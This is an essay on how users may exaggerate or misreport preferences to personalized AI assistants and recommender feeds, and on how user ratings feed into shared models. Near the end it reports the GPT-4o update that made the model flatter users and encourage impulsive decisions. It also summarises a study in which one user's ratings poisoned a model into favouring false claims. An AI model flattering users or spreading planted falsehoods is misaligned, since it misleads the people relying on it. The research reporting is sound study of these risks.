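Real scales have a minimum and a maximum, and the cancellation fails when one side reaches its limit before the other. Suppose 80% of users want 4 and 20% want 9, so the true average is again 5. The minority would have to ask for 11.67 to get a 9, but they can ask for at most 10, while the majority still has plenty of room to exaggerate downward. The table shows where the reports settle when each user responds as well as possible to the others.

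| | Honest reports | Exaggeration, no ends | Exaggeration, scale from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of those who want 4 | 4 | 3.33 | 3.48 |
| Setting they get | 4.4 | 4 | 4 |
| Report of those who want 9 | 9 | 11.67 | 10 |
| Setting they get | 7.4 | 9 | 7.91 |
| Average report | 5 | 5 | 4.78 |

The average report falls from 5 to about 4.8, although nobody's preferences have changed. The minority still does better than if everyone reported honestly, but its result is more than a point short of what it wants, while the majority gets exactly what it wants. If opinion were evenly balanced around the middle of the scale, both sides would reach the ends of the scale together and the average would stay accurate. The distortion therefore works against small groups with strong preferences.

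Most of these methods ask users for comparisons rather than numbers, which makes exaggeration less obvious but still possible. The system treats consistent choices as evidence of strong preferences, so users can exaggerate by choosing more consistently than their true preferences warrant.

Suppose a version of reward factorization has one base function, bluntness, and a penalty weight of 1. A user makes ten comparisons, and in each, one reply is one unit blunter than the other. If the user's true weight on bluntness is 1, they would pick the blunter reply about 73% of the time, so they might honestly pick it 7 times out of 10. The system would then estimate a weight of only 0.58. Insincerely picking the blunter reply one more time would raise the estimate to 0.90, which nearly offsets the penalty, and doing so twice would raise it to 1.24, which more than offsets it.

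### Training that stays close to a reference model

Personal training can also pull users toward the crowd through the shared model it starts from, because it usually keeps RLHF's penalty for moving too far from that *reference model*. The penalty limits how far training can exploit errors in a reward model fitted to limited data. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, uses the standard formula for the result. With a penalty weight of $\beta$, user $i$'s model gives response $y$ with probability

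$$\pi_i(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R_i(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is its probability under the reference model and $R_i(y)$ is the user's estimated reward.

Suppose a prompt has two possible replies, a gentle reply A and a blunt reply B, and the reference model gives B 20% of the time, or odds of 1 to 4. If the user's true reward for B is 1 higher than for A and $\beta = 1$, personal training multiplies those odds by $e$, about 2.72, and B appears about 40% of the time. The user prefers B but still gets A about 60% of the time.

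If the user makes the gap look like 3, training multiplies the odds of B by $e^3$, about 20, and B appears 83% of the time. A user with a gap of 1 picks B over A in 73% of comparisons, and a user with a gap of 3 does so in 95%. A user with a gap of 1 can therefore make it look like 3 by picking B in most of the comparisons where they would otherwise pick A.

Asking for too much on the slider overshoots the target, but here a user who always likes B better gains from every further increase in its probability. The only checks on exaggeration are therefore the largest gap the system will record and the damage from straying too far from the reference model. That damage can be real, because an inflated reward also inflates the reward model's errors.

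The incentive to exaggerate disappears if the system always gives the reply with the highest estimated reward, because tripling the gap between two replies doesn't change which one scores higher. Kang evaluates learning methods by their top-ranked reply, so his results concern whether a system ranks replies correctly for each user, not how strongly it favors the top one. But a system that always follows the ranking loses the reference model's protection against errors in that ranking.

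### When exaggeration backfires

Pooling is meant to correct noise in users' reported preferences, and a user who exaggerates to cancel the correction brings the noise back. People are often unsure what they want from an assistant. Someone may ask for an 8 after one afternoon of use and find over the following year that a 7 suits them better.

In the slider example, suppose all the error in a report comes from this kind of uncertainty. With honest reports, the squared gap between a user's setting and their true taste averages 2.4. It rises to 4 if users scale up their reports to undo the pull toward the average. A user who knows their own taste no better than the system assumes should report honestly and let other people's data help.

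Exaggeration pays for users who know something that the system doesn't. Some know their taste precisely after years of using assistants. Others know that their taste is unusual, which the system can't tell from a few reports. If a user's true taste lies a distance $d$ from the average, honest reporting leaves an expected squared error of

$$(1-w)^2 d^2 + w^2 E.$$

The first term is the loss from the pull toward the average, which grows quickly for users far from the average. A little exaggeration reduces the total whenever $d^2$ is greater than $T$, or in the example, when a user's taste is more than about 2.4 points from the average. Exaggerating enough to undo the pull completely reduces the total only beyond 4 points. A user whose true taste is 8, but who senses it only as accurately as the system assumes, therefore gains slightly from mild exaggeration and loses from a full correction.

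This defense of pooling is weaker if users know what they want but the system misreads their reports. Exaggerating a request then strengthens the signal without adding to the error, so everyone whose taste differs from the average gains by doing it. Systems that infer preferences from ordinary conversation probably face both this error and users' own errors about what they want.

Experiments with simulated users support the view that pooling mainly fails people with unusual preferences. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a method whose training objective combines a term for the individual user with a term for users in general. It predicted preferences best on average, beating separate models for each user by up to 6%. But one of the eight simulated users in one dataset agreed with the majority on only 33% of comparisons. A model trained only on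 that user's data preserved their preferences, while the pooled method captured them only in part, so that user would have had the most to gain from exaggerating.

Puech and colleagues found a similar problem in methods that start everyone from the population average. On a test with eight new student profiles, two such methods scored 23 out of 100, while learning about each student separately scored 30. They suggest the average fit some students poorly. But when every student had a different combination of traits, one of these methods beat learning about each student separately by about 10 points.

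CODuel limits the harm by modeling how widely tastes vary and by borrowing from other users' data only while doing so has predicted users' choices better than their own data alone. When simulated users had nothing in common, CODuel without this check had a 13% higher shortfall than with no borrowing. But the check uses average performance across past users, so an unusual user's model can still be pulled toward tastes they don't share.

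Cai and colleagues give extra weight in training to people whose preferences are hard to learn. This should reduce unusual users' need to exaggerate. It could also create a new reason to misreport, since users whose preferences seem hard to learn would gain more influence over the shared starting point.

Exaggeration can't help users satisfy some unusual tastes. Kang proves that a system with shared features and personal weights learns efficiently only if its users' preferences, taken together, vary along every direction that could change someone's best response. If only one user cares about a quality, such as whether an assistant uses regional slang, the shared features may not capture it at all. If they don't, the system can't offer that user the behavior, however strongly the user reports wanting it.

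The incentive to exaggerate from partial pooling also fades as a user supplies more data. If the system averages $n$ independent reports from the same person, the error variance falls to $E/n$ and the weight on that person rises to $T/(T+E/n)$. In the example, the weight grows from 0.6 after one report to 0.94 after ten, when honest reports give the user who wants 8 a setting of about 7.8. The influence of a reference model doesn't fade this way. Even if the user's reward gap were known to be exactly 1, the formula would still give them reply B only 40% of the time, unless engineers lowered the penalty as they learned more about the user.

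### Amplified updates in federated learning

Researchers have studied this kind of exaggeration most closely in *federated learning*, in which phones, hospitals or companies train a common model without sharing their data. Each participant works out how the model's weights should change to suit its own data and sends that update to a server, which averages the updates from all participants. A participant exaggerates by multiplying its update by a number greater than 1.

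Yang and colleagues average users' updates in this way to build each group's starting point. They treat conflicts between updates as an obstacle to training, not as a reason for users to distort them. But a user who amplified an update could move the starting point closer to their own taste and need fewer examples to finish personalizing their model.

Zhang, Wei and Berry (2021), in *Faithful Edge Federated Learning*, find that participants with unusual data and relatively many examples have the most reason to amplify their updates or leave, because they have enough data to learn alone and the average fits them badly. The mathematical argument compares upper limits on error, so it doesn't establish who actually gains, but the results of a small simulation are consistent with it. Two participants had 50 and 400 examples. When their data were similar, the smaller participant did best with an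 amplification slightly above 1. When their data were very different, it did best with unlimited amplification, which amounts to ignoring the other participant.

Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues (2024) reach a similar condition for participants who jointly estimate an average in *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*. A participant benefits from scaling up its report when its true value is far from the group's, relative to the noise in the combined estimate. In another of their examples, four participants want a shared number to be 0, 1, 2 and 0.5, and the one who wants 2 cares three times as much as the others. Honest training gives 1.25. If the participant who wants 0 triples its updates, the result drops to about 0.94. That participant's loss falls from 1.56 to 0.88, while the loss of the one who wants 2 rises from 3.69 to 5.39.

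Chakarov and colleagues find that when many participants amplify at once, the estimate becomes biased and noisier, and everyone ends up with a larger error. On the slider without ends, everyone could exaggerate and still get what they wanted because each user had a separate setting to correct, but federated participants share a single result. The shared parts of personal models are closer to the federated case, because all users rely on the same base functions or starting point.

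Research on remedies has focused on payments. Zhang and colleagues use an approximate version of Sun and colleagues' proposed charge. Chakarov and colleagues designed payments that sum to zero across participants and make honesty nearly the best strategy. In experiments on handwritten characters, tweets and lines of Shakespeare, these payments removed the gain from amplifying updates.

The most recent scheme, from Chen and Wang's *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026), needs no central server. In a simple estimation task, they show that a participant can reduce its own error by amplifying its updates, but that this increases the group's error. By their formula, one participant out of ten who triples its updates lowers its squared error by about 31%. With the scheme's payments, the total that anyone can gain by cheating stays finite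 however long training continues, and the model still converges to the right answer.

Personal assistants allow a simpler remedy than payments, because each user can get a different result. Puech and colleagues recommend that a real tutoring system let students see and change the teaching style chosen for them. A student who can select worked examples directly has no need to distort a series of comparisons to get them. This works only for traits that the system can label and offer as a control. The base functions that a network learns from other users' comparisons don't always match anything a person would recognize.

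## How people behave when a personalized system learns from them

The calculations so far assume that users work out how a system treats their reports and adjust the reports accordingly. The best evidence on whether real people do this comes from recommendation feeds such as those of TikTok, Spotify and YouTube. Each user has their own feed, which changes with what they watch, skip and like. Even so, many people do these things partly to train the feed.

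### An experiment with a music player

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this by observing people's behavior as well as asking them about it. They recruited 750 people online and analyzed 657, after excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme results. Each participant used a custom music player for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart each song. The player chose songs at random for everyone, so participants' actions did not affect what they heard. Any difference between groups had to come from what the researchers had told them.

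Half the participants learned at the start that they would get personal recommendations based on their behavior at the end. The other half learned that the study was about what music the general population likes. Before the second session, one group heard that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, another heard that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest heard nothing new.

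The group that expected likes to count rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 in the group that expected listening time to count. The paper's abstract gives the ratio as 1.9, but these averages make it about 1.8. The uninformed group was roughly midway between the two. The message about listening time never mentioned likes, so people who received it seem to have inferred that likes had become less useful.

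Expecting personal recommendations also led participants, on average, to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skip 3 more songs within the first five seconds and click the other controls 6.9 more times. They spent less time on each song, as if they were giving up some listening pleasure to supply more information.

People therefore did more to influence the outcome when it was personal. But the comparison group expected no music in return, so the experiment doesn't compare a personal feed with a shared one. It also can't show that anyone gave a false report, because Cen and colleagues never observed people's true tastes. Someone who clicks "like" more often may be marking more of the songs they enjoy.

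Puzzlingly, learning which signals counted changed behavior about as much among people who expected no recommendations as among people who expected them. If everyone had been trying to get better recommendations, the effect should have been larger in the second group. Participants may have brought habits from other apps, or some may have done what the instructions seemed to ask for. The researchers argue that such compliance can't be the main explanation, because the promise of recommendations also changed behavior that the instructions never mentioned.

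The follow-up questionnaire gives clearer evidence of false reports. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to hear more punk, saying "sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm". Others withheld likes from songs they enjoyed to avoid a feed full of the same artist, or kept several accounts for different purposes. About 47% of participants described similar behavior on their own apps. That figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers, and its totals varied widely over ten attempts. The question also gave examples of the behavior, which may have encouraged people to report it.

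### Why minorities have more to correct

Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, surveyed 100 American TikTok users, and nearly 60% said they took deliberate steps to shape their feeds. Many of these steps were honest, such as watching more of what they wanted to see, but others misrepresented their interests, such as watching a whole video on a favored topic despite having no interest in that video.

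The survey also asked which videos people would watch if they wanted the app to show them more sports. Most picked videos about beard-cutting and weight loss, and they often explained their choices by what they thought men and women like. People exaggerate whatever they believe the system uses, and those beliefs may be wrong.

Haupt and colleagues then built a model with two stages. In a trial period, the platform shows a new user varied content and records what they watch. It then recommends the kind of content that seems to suit them best. The platform has the same objective as its users, but it treats what they watch as a true record of their tastes. In the paper's main example, majority users watch what they like, while minority users watch everything aimed at their group, including things they dislike, and avoid mainstream content they would enjoy.

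For example, suppose an app has 3,000 new users: 1,000 opera fans and 2,000 football fans. Opera fans enjoy 60% of cooking clips and 70% of opera clips, while football fans enjoy 95% of cooking clips and 5% of opera clips. The app shows everyone one clip of each kind, then fills each person's feed with either opera or football, whichever suits most of the people who behaved the same way. If everyone watches only what they enjoy, the numbers are as follows.

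| Behavior in the trial | Opera fans | Football fans | Resulting feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches both clips | 420 | 95 | Opera |
| Watches cooking, skips opera | 180 | 1,805 | Football |
| Skips cooking, watches opera | 280 | 5 | Opera |
| Skips both clips | 120 | 95 | Opera |

The app gives the wrong feed to 18% of opera fans and about 10% of football fans. An opera fan can guarantee the right feed by skipping the cooking clip even if it looks good, or by watching the whole opera clip even if it's dull.

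Now suppose all the opera fans start skipping the cooking clip and the company updates the app with the new data. Everybody who watches the cooking clip is now a football fan, including the 95 who also watch the opera clip. An opera fan who still behaves honestly will get the right feed only if they dislike the cooking clip. Their chance of getting it falls from 82% to 40%, so they now have much more reason to skip a clip they would enjoy.

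The app could ignore the cooking clip and tell users so. Haupt and colleagues call this remedy an automatic incognito mode. Opera fans could then enjoy the clip without affecting their recommendations, but only 70% of those who behaved honestly would get an opera feed. Asking people directly which feed they want would avoid this loss. As the paper points out, explicit controls don't force users to choose between enjoying something now and getting better recommendations later.

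Minorities can be badly served even when nobody acts strategically. In *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, Haupt (2025) studies a recommender that is designed to serve users well but observes each person's taste with some error. If the errors are equally large for both groups, minority content's share of recommendations never exceeds the minority's share of users. If a fifth of users belong to the minority and the typical error is as large as the difference between the two groups' tastes, only about 6% of all users get minority content. The recommender then serves about 19% of the minority correctly, compared with 97% of the majority. Partial pooling has a similar effect. The pattern can reverse if the system measures the minority's tastes much more accurately than the majority's.

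### Correcting a system and hiding from it

In these examples, the user's only complaint is that the system draws crude conclusions. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, describe a movie app with only three categories of viewer: those who watch only horror, those who watch only comedy, and those who watch anything. A horror fan who clicks on the few comedies they like ends up in the last category, and half of their recommendations are then comedies. If they ignore every comedy, the app recommends horror and they are happier. The company also earns more, because its revenue comes from clicks and the viewer clicks more often.

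This hurts the company later, because its records now make it look as if the viewer never enjoys comedy. If the company considers demoting violent films, it will misjudge what this person would watch instead. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry prove that such forecasts can be badly wrong even when the company changes its algorithm only slightly. They also show that giving the app more detailed categories can backfire, because doing so may remove the category that a user was relying on.

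People also distort their behavior to hide an interest. Haupt and colleagues surveyed 100 TikTok users, one of whom had a strong interest in religion but wanted to pursue it somewhere less frivolous. When asked how a private mode would change their behavior, 10 users said they would watch content they now avoided because they didn't want to be associated with it. Another 9 said they would watch things they liked but didn't want filling their feeds, and 9 said they would explore more.

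A better recommender would help people who worry about a cluttered feed, but not people who don't want the company to know about an interest. The single-use condition fails for the second group because what they watch both entertains them and creates a record. Personalization can strengthen their motive to hide an interest, since it depends on keeping information about each person's interests.

### When the provider has other aims

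Like the patient who consulted a drug maker's assistant, people may also misreport because they expect the provider to use honest answers against them. Suppose a shopping assistant earns more when customers pay more, and a customer would pay up to $100 for some headphones. The assistant offers them for $95 if the customer admits this, but for $70 if the customer claims to be only browsing. The customer therefore has a reason to lie even though the assistant understands them perfectly.

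Cen, Ilyas and Mądry give the user and the platform separate payoffs. The platform first commits to how it will learn from the user's behavior and act on what it learns. The user then chooses the behavior that works best for them in the long run. For example, a movie company may earn the same from a click whether or not the viewer enjoys the film. The more the company's earnings depend on things the viewer doesn't want, the less the viewer gains by helping it learn.

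*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the classic account of this problem, in which one person has information and another, with slightly different aims, makes the decision. Suppose a user's preferred answer length falls between 0 and 10 on some scale, and the provider always prefers answers one point longer. If the provider believed exact requests and added its extra point, users would ask for one point less than they wanted. The provider would learn to expect this, and exact requests would no longer be informative.

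The usual assumptions are that every wish is equally likely and that dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between the wish and the actual length. Under these assumptions, users can credibly tell the provider only whether they want more or less than 7. The provider then sets the length to 9.5 for those who want more and 4.5 for those who want less. Someone who wants exactly 7 ends up 2.5 points away in either case, although the user and the provider disagree by only one point.

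Much of this loss arises because the provider decides on the length after receiving the request. If it had to add exactly one point to every request, almost every user could ask for one point less and get the length they wanted. A binding setting can therefore help even when the provider's aims differ from the user's, because the user knows what length each request will produce.

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry call an algorithm trustworthy only if users have no reason to act strategically and receive at least a minimum benefit. They recommend letting people choose among several algorithms and give meaningful feedback.

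### Which of these behaviors count as misreporting

People who click "like" more often because their likes now affect what the system plays aren't misreporting if they do like the songs. If they click "like" on a song they hate, they are making a false report about that song, even if the click conveys something true about their taste in music. Whether that click counts as misreporting overall depends on whether it means "I like this song" or "play me more like this".

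Keeping quiet about an interest is a false report only if the system treats the silence as evidence that the user isn't interested. A video feed often does, because skipping a video looks the same whether the viewer finds it boring or embarrassing. A headphone buyer who pretends to be only browsing is the clearest case of misreporting. The seller understands the claim as the buyer intends, and the buyer gains only because it is false.

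Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, think users seldom act strategically. They expect users mostly to pick what they like best at the time, and doubt that users think through how a whole platform will respond to them. They think content creators and sellers are much more likely to act strategically. They also expect people to manipulate recommendations less if systems explain themselves and let users state their preferences.

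Part of this disagreement is about definitions. A user might play a track they don't much like so that an app will suggest better ones by the same artist. Boutilier and colleagues call this planning if the app is designed to serve the user's interests, and strategic if the user is resisting an app that promotes content regardless of those interests. Much of the behavior that Cen and colleagues found would count as planning under this definition.

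The surveys still suggest that people commonly steer their feeds. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), a majority of 100 people said they had deliberately engaged with or avoided content to change their own feeds, and 32 had tried to change other people's. But in the TikTok survey, 59 of 100 respondents said a private mode wouldn't change what they watched, though 14 of them said using it would make their recommendations less personal. Both surveys were small, and neither shows how often people distort their behavior or how much difference it makes.

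### Users who disagree with themselves

All of this assumes that people have a true preference to report or conceal. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies people whose impulses conflict with their considered wishes. In the model, a person deliberately decides whether to start watching or listening to something, but impulse determines how long they continue. The algorithm tries to maximize that time.

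Suppose someone wants calm music while working because a favorite singer distracts them. They listen to the singer for 40 minutes at a time and to calm music for 10. If they always accept both, an app that maximizes listening time would recommend the singer. To get it to recommend calm music instead, they would have to refuse the singer more than three quarters of the time, so that each recommendation of the singer produces less than 10 minutes of listening on average. They would also miss some music they would have enjoyed each time they refused.

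Shirali proves that people can steer the algorithm only if they look far enough ahead for these refusals to be worthwhile. Everyone else gets results that serve the algorithm's objective. Giving users a slightly inconvenient way to signal disapproval, such as an extra click, greatly reduces how far ahead they need to look. Shirali suggests that a therapy chatbot could create the same conflict if it kept people talking with affirming replies that delayed real progress.

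It's hard to say which report is honest. Listening to the singer for 40 minutes accurately reveals an impulse but misrepresents what the person wants from the app, while refusing to listen shows what they want but hides the impulse. A system that learns only from behavior has no way to determine which preference it should follow.

A personalized system can't easily distinguish a lasting preference from a temporary influence. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a temporary campaign changed what people engaged with on a platform. The recommender learned from the new behavior, and the change in engagement persisted after the campaign ended.

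### How far chatbots resemble feeds

Chatbots with memory learn from ordinary behavior, much as feeds do. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that ChatGPT had created 96% of the memory entries studied without any detected command from the user. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) similarly found that only 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates came from direct commands. Users therefore influence what ChatGPT remembers mainly through ordinary conversation.

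It is hard to hide something from a chatbot after mentioning it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) shows that asking ChatGPT to forget a fact doesn't remove it. Deleting the message that contained the fact may not be enough either, because the chatbot's later replies can still reveal it. According to a review of earlier research in *What should AI forget?* (2026), people often misunderstand what deleting data achieves. Someone who wants to keep an interest out of an assistant's memory may do best never to mention it, much as they might avoid watching a video about it on TikTok.

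People want more control over what a chatbot remembers. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), a study of chatbots that people set up for emotional support, participants disagreed about whether a chatbot should keep everything. One suggested temporarily blocking some memories. Companion-chatbot users interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) discussed inspecting, changing and deleting memories, and sometimes tried to close, redirect or restart a conversation. These actions may express honest wishes about what the chatbot should use, so they aren't evidence of lying.

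Chatbots also differ from feeds in ways that should reduce misreporting. Someone who wants punk from a music app may have to "like" a bad song to get it, but a chatbot user who wants blunt answers can ask for them. Distorting a conversation also hurts the user more than skipping a video does. A user who hides a medical condition to keep it out of an assistant's memory may get worse medical advice.

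Ratings give people even less reason to act strategically, because the benefit is hard to see. *Feedback by Design* (2026) describes useful feedback to chatbots as sparse, partly because users may be unable to check an answer or may struggle to explain what was wrong with it. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a 2026 study with eBay users and staff, found that requests for feedback often did not mention a direct benefit to the person giving it. A message saying that feedback will "help improve the model" mainly describes a benefit to the company.

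Direct evidence that people misreport their preferences to assistants is much more limited than the evidence about feeds. This could change if companies made the effects of feedback more visible. In the music experiment, people gave more ratings when they expected something in return. If a thumbs-up clearly changed a user's own assistant, people would probably use the button more, and some would start rating answers to influence the assistant rather than to report their quality.

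## When feedback on a personal assistant also trains the shared model

A rating that steers one person's assistant may also be used to train the shared model. The single-use condition then fails, because the user uses one rating to tell the company both what they want from their own assistant and what it should teach a model that serves millions of other people.

### From one thumbs-up to the shared weights

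If someone gives a thumbs-up to a blunt reply about their business plan, their own assistant may pick up the preference for bluntness through its memory. Ratings can also feed personalization directly. According to OpenAI's guide *ChatGPT Pulse*, a subscriber's thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an item in their daily briefing helped decide which topics they saw later. If the subscriber had left "Improve the model for everyone" on, OpenAI also trained on any Pulse activity that became part of their chat history.

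Feedback takes a longer route to the shared weights. *CharacterFlywheel*, a paper from Meta (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), gives one of the most detailed accounts, covering 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Engineers filter users' chats for privacy and safety, remove near-duplicates and let no single character supply more than 3% of the sample. They also train a smaller model to predict, from a conversation and a reply, whether the user will give that reply a thumbs-up. After training on a limited number of ratings, this model can score any reply, including replies that no user has seen.

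Engineers can use such a score in reinforcement learning or in rejection sampling, where the model writes several replies to the same message and engineers train the next version to imitate the one with the best score. Both methods change the weights for everybody, including the person who clicked. The effect may take months to arrive. OpenAI, for example, made five major updates to GPT-4o during its first year in ChatGPT.

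Companies have trained shared models on user feedback for some time. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, note that OpenAI combined ChatGPT users' feedback on false answers with other labeled comparisons to train reward models, which made GPT-4 less likely than its predecessor to invent facts.

### What opting out covers

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* set out the current rules for personal accounts. All three companies let people keep ordinary chats out of training but make an exception for feedback.

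| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Google (Gemini) | Anthropic (Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do ordinary chats train models? | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, while the "Keep activity" setting is on | Only if the user allows it, apart from chats flagged for safety review |
| What can feedback release after the user has said no? | The whole conversation | The last 24 hours of chats | The whole conversation |
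| Is there a private mode that keeps chats out of training? | Yes, temporary chats | Yes, temporary chats | Yes, incognito chats |

A ChatGPT user who has opted out of training can still add a long conversation to OpenAI's training data by rating one answer. Notebookcheck, a technology site, lists this first among the things it thinks most people miss about the opt-out. OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' data by default, but Anthropic may still train on a business conversation if an employee rates it. The owner of a company account can turn off the rating buttons.

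Whether someone can keep personalization while refusing to train the shared model depends on the company. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes memory and model training as separate settings, so a user can have an assistant that remembers them without letting their chats train the shared model. Google's Memory feature draws on chats saved under the "Keep activity" setting, and Google may train on those same chats. A Gemini user who turns the setting off can still write instructions for their assistant, but Memory can no longer draw on their new chats.

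Personal settings can also be used in training. When a Claude user rates an answer, Anthropic stores any custom style or preferences along with the conversation. If a ChatGPT user has left training on, OpenAI may train on their saved memories as well as their chats, according to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*. A written instruction such as "be direct with me" came closest to meeting all four conditions, provided that the company never trains on it. Under these terms, whether the company can train on it often depends on a setting the user may never have looked at.

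### How ratings changed everyone's ChatGPT

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that led the model to flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI already trained its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. It believes that the new signal and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

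This is good evidence that ratings can move a shared model, though OpenAI called its assessment early and did not separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of other changes in the same update, such as how the model used memory and recent information. OpenAI's tests also did not catch the problem. A small group of users who tried the new version liked it, and the company released it although some expert testers felt something was slightly off.

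This could have happened without anyone misreporting their preferences. A person who enjoys praise for their own poem can honestly give it a thumbs-up without wanting the model to praise everyone's poems. They are rating one answer, but OpenAI used such ratings as evidence of how the model should behave in general. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI admitted to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. It also said that a single default couldn't suit 500 million weekly users, and promised them more ways to adjust their own assistants.

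Meta ran into similar trouble. Nie and colleagues tried to predict several kinds of user behavior, including thumbs-up, thumbs-down, "love" reactions and whether the person kept chatting. In a small study, the predictions of thumbs-up and continued chatting mostly agreed with a reward model built from trained annotators' judgments, but the team still concluded that such predictions were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning.

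One reason was the timing of users' feedback. Users often rewarded the final answer but not the helpful clarifying question before it, so the predictor learned to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. They also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model was thanking them or wishing them good night, which rewarded flattery. Some activities, such as romantic role-play, had a different ratio of positive to negative ratings than others, so the predictor could base its score on the activity instead of the reply's quality. The predictor also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

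Meta eventually used annotators' preferences as its main signal and kept the two more reliable user signals only as extra scores for choosing replies in rejection sampling. It did so partly because version 12 had been optimized too heavily for a reward model's scores. The reward model for user traffic scored version 12's replies above the previous version's about 71% of the time, but one measure of how much people used the characters fell by 2.9%.

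These distortions also make it hard for an individual to exaggerate effectively. A user who gives a blunt answer a thumbs-up to move the shared model toward bluntness may instead teach it that people like long answers, or that they like whatever comes last.

### How much one user can change

A persistent user can overcome this uncertainty on a narrow subject. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) tested whether one person could plant false information in a shared model only by writing prompts and rating the answers, as any customer can. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on a mixture of this person's ratings and ordinary ones. The false information included financial news, such as a sudden collapse in share prices.

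The researchers then asked the model to choose between a true and a false statement about each subject. Between 250 and 1,000 ratings from the one user led it to favor the false statement 75% to 87% of the time, compared with 34% without them. Even when the researchers added 10,000 ordinary ratings to 1,000 false ones, the model favored the false statement 73% of the time. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a company that checked only overall quality would probably miss the effect. The 2026 workshop version of *LLM Hypnosis* reports that the effect persists under a second training method.

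The weak dilution is less surprising once one looks at what the ordinary ratings were about. They came from unrelated conversations, so nobody else was rating answers on the targeted subjects. Suppose that a model's behavior on some topic simply reflects the average rating on that topic. If one user supplies $k$ ratings and everyone else supplies $m$, the user's share of the influence is

$$\frac{k}{k+m}.$$

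On a common question, such as how bluntly to review a business plan, one user's rating might be averaged with a million others, so exaggerating by two points would move the shared model by two millionths of a point. On a subject with only 10 ratings from other people, someone who submits 250 ratings has 96% of the influence, even if the company has millions of ratings on other subjects. Real training doesn't separate topics this neatly, because what a model learns about one can affect its answers on another.

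Strictly speaking, even two millionths of a point means that the rule isn't strategyproof. But a user who cares only about their own assistant would hardly bother to exaggerate. They could write "be direct with me" and get most of what they want today, whereas months of exaggerating would barely change the model. Under partial pooling, where their assistant partly follows the average of everyone's reports, they still have a reason to exaggerate, but almost all of it comes from the weight on their own report. If that weight is 0.6 and there are a million users, their influence through the average raises it to 0.6000004.

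A user can have a lot of influence over the shared model on a rare topic and still have no reason to use it. Someone who wants their assistant to treat a false claim about share prices as true can tell it to do so, without affecting anyone else. Among self-regarding users, those with the strongest motive to influence the shared model want something that no instruction can produce, such as good poetry in a small regional language. They need the company to train the model differently, and there may be so few of them that each person's ratings make a difference. Most of them would get what they want by rating honestly and often, but a reader who finds a poem merely dull might rate it as terrible in the hope that the company will notice the weakness sooner.

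Other people want to change what everybody else's assistant says, for example to sell something. Hilel and colleagues show that such a person might succeed. They don't show how many people want this, or whether the method would work on a commercial model that learns from many signals besides ratings. Meta's practice of removing near-duplicate conversations might discard much of what one persistent user submits, though neither paper tested this.

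### One click with two jobs

Misreporting can also come from a conflict within a single user. A user might like blunt answers but think that the shared model should be gentle, because many people consult it when they are upset. If their assistant gives them a blunt answer, a thumbs-up accurately reports what they want for themselves, but it encourages the company to make the model blunter for everyone. A thumbs-down encourages the company to make the model gentler, but it misreports what they want for themselves. If they don't rate the answer, neither their assistant nor the company learns anything from them.

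Unlike the user of a sluggish slider, who could report honestly and accept a worse result, this user cannot give an honest rating, because any rating is false either as feedback on the personal assistant or as training data for the shared model.

A small example shows what they might do instead. Ten colleagues each have their own instance of an office assistant. Each submits one number for bluntness, which sets their own instance exactly, and the supplier trains the shared model to match the average of the ten. The other nine numbers average 5. Our user wants 8 for their own instance and 3 for the shared model. If they dislike a squared point of error equally in either place, they should choose the report $r$ that minimizes

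$$(r-8)^2 + \left(\frac{r+45}{10}-3\right)^2.$$

The user's best request is about 7.8, slightly below the 8 they want from their own instance, because they also care about the shared model, where they want 3. If they care ten times as much about the shared model as about their own instance, their best request is about 5.9, and the supplier would wrongly conclude that they have moderate tastes. With a million people submitting numbers, the user would ask for 8 unless their concern for the shared model grew with the number of people it serves.

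People may rarely think about the conflict, because the feedback buttons don't prompt them to. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and analyzed the product's feedback features at the time. They found that the design encouraged individuals to rate the model's performance quickly and often, and discouraged them from discussing answers or giving feedback as a group. Someone looking at a thumbs-up button naturally asks whether the answer was good for them. Most of the harm from using the same click to personalize an assistant and train the shared model may therefore come from companies misreading honest ratings, as in the GPT-4o episode.

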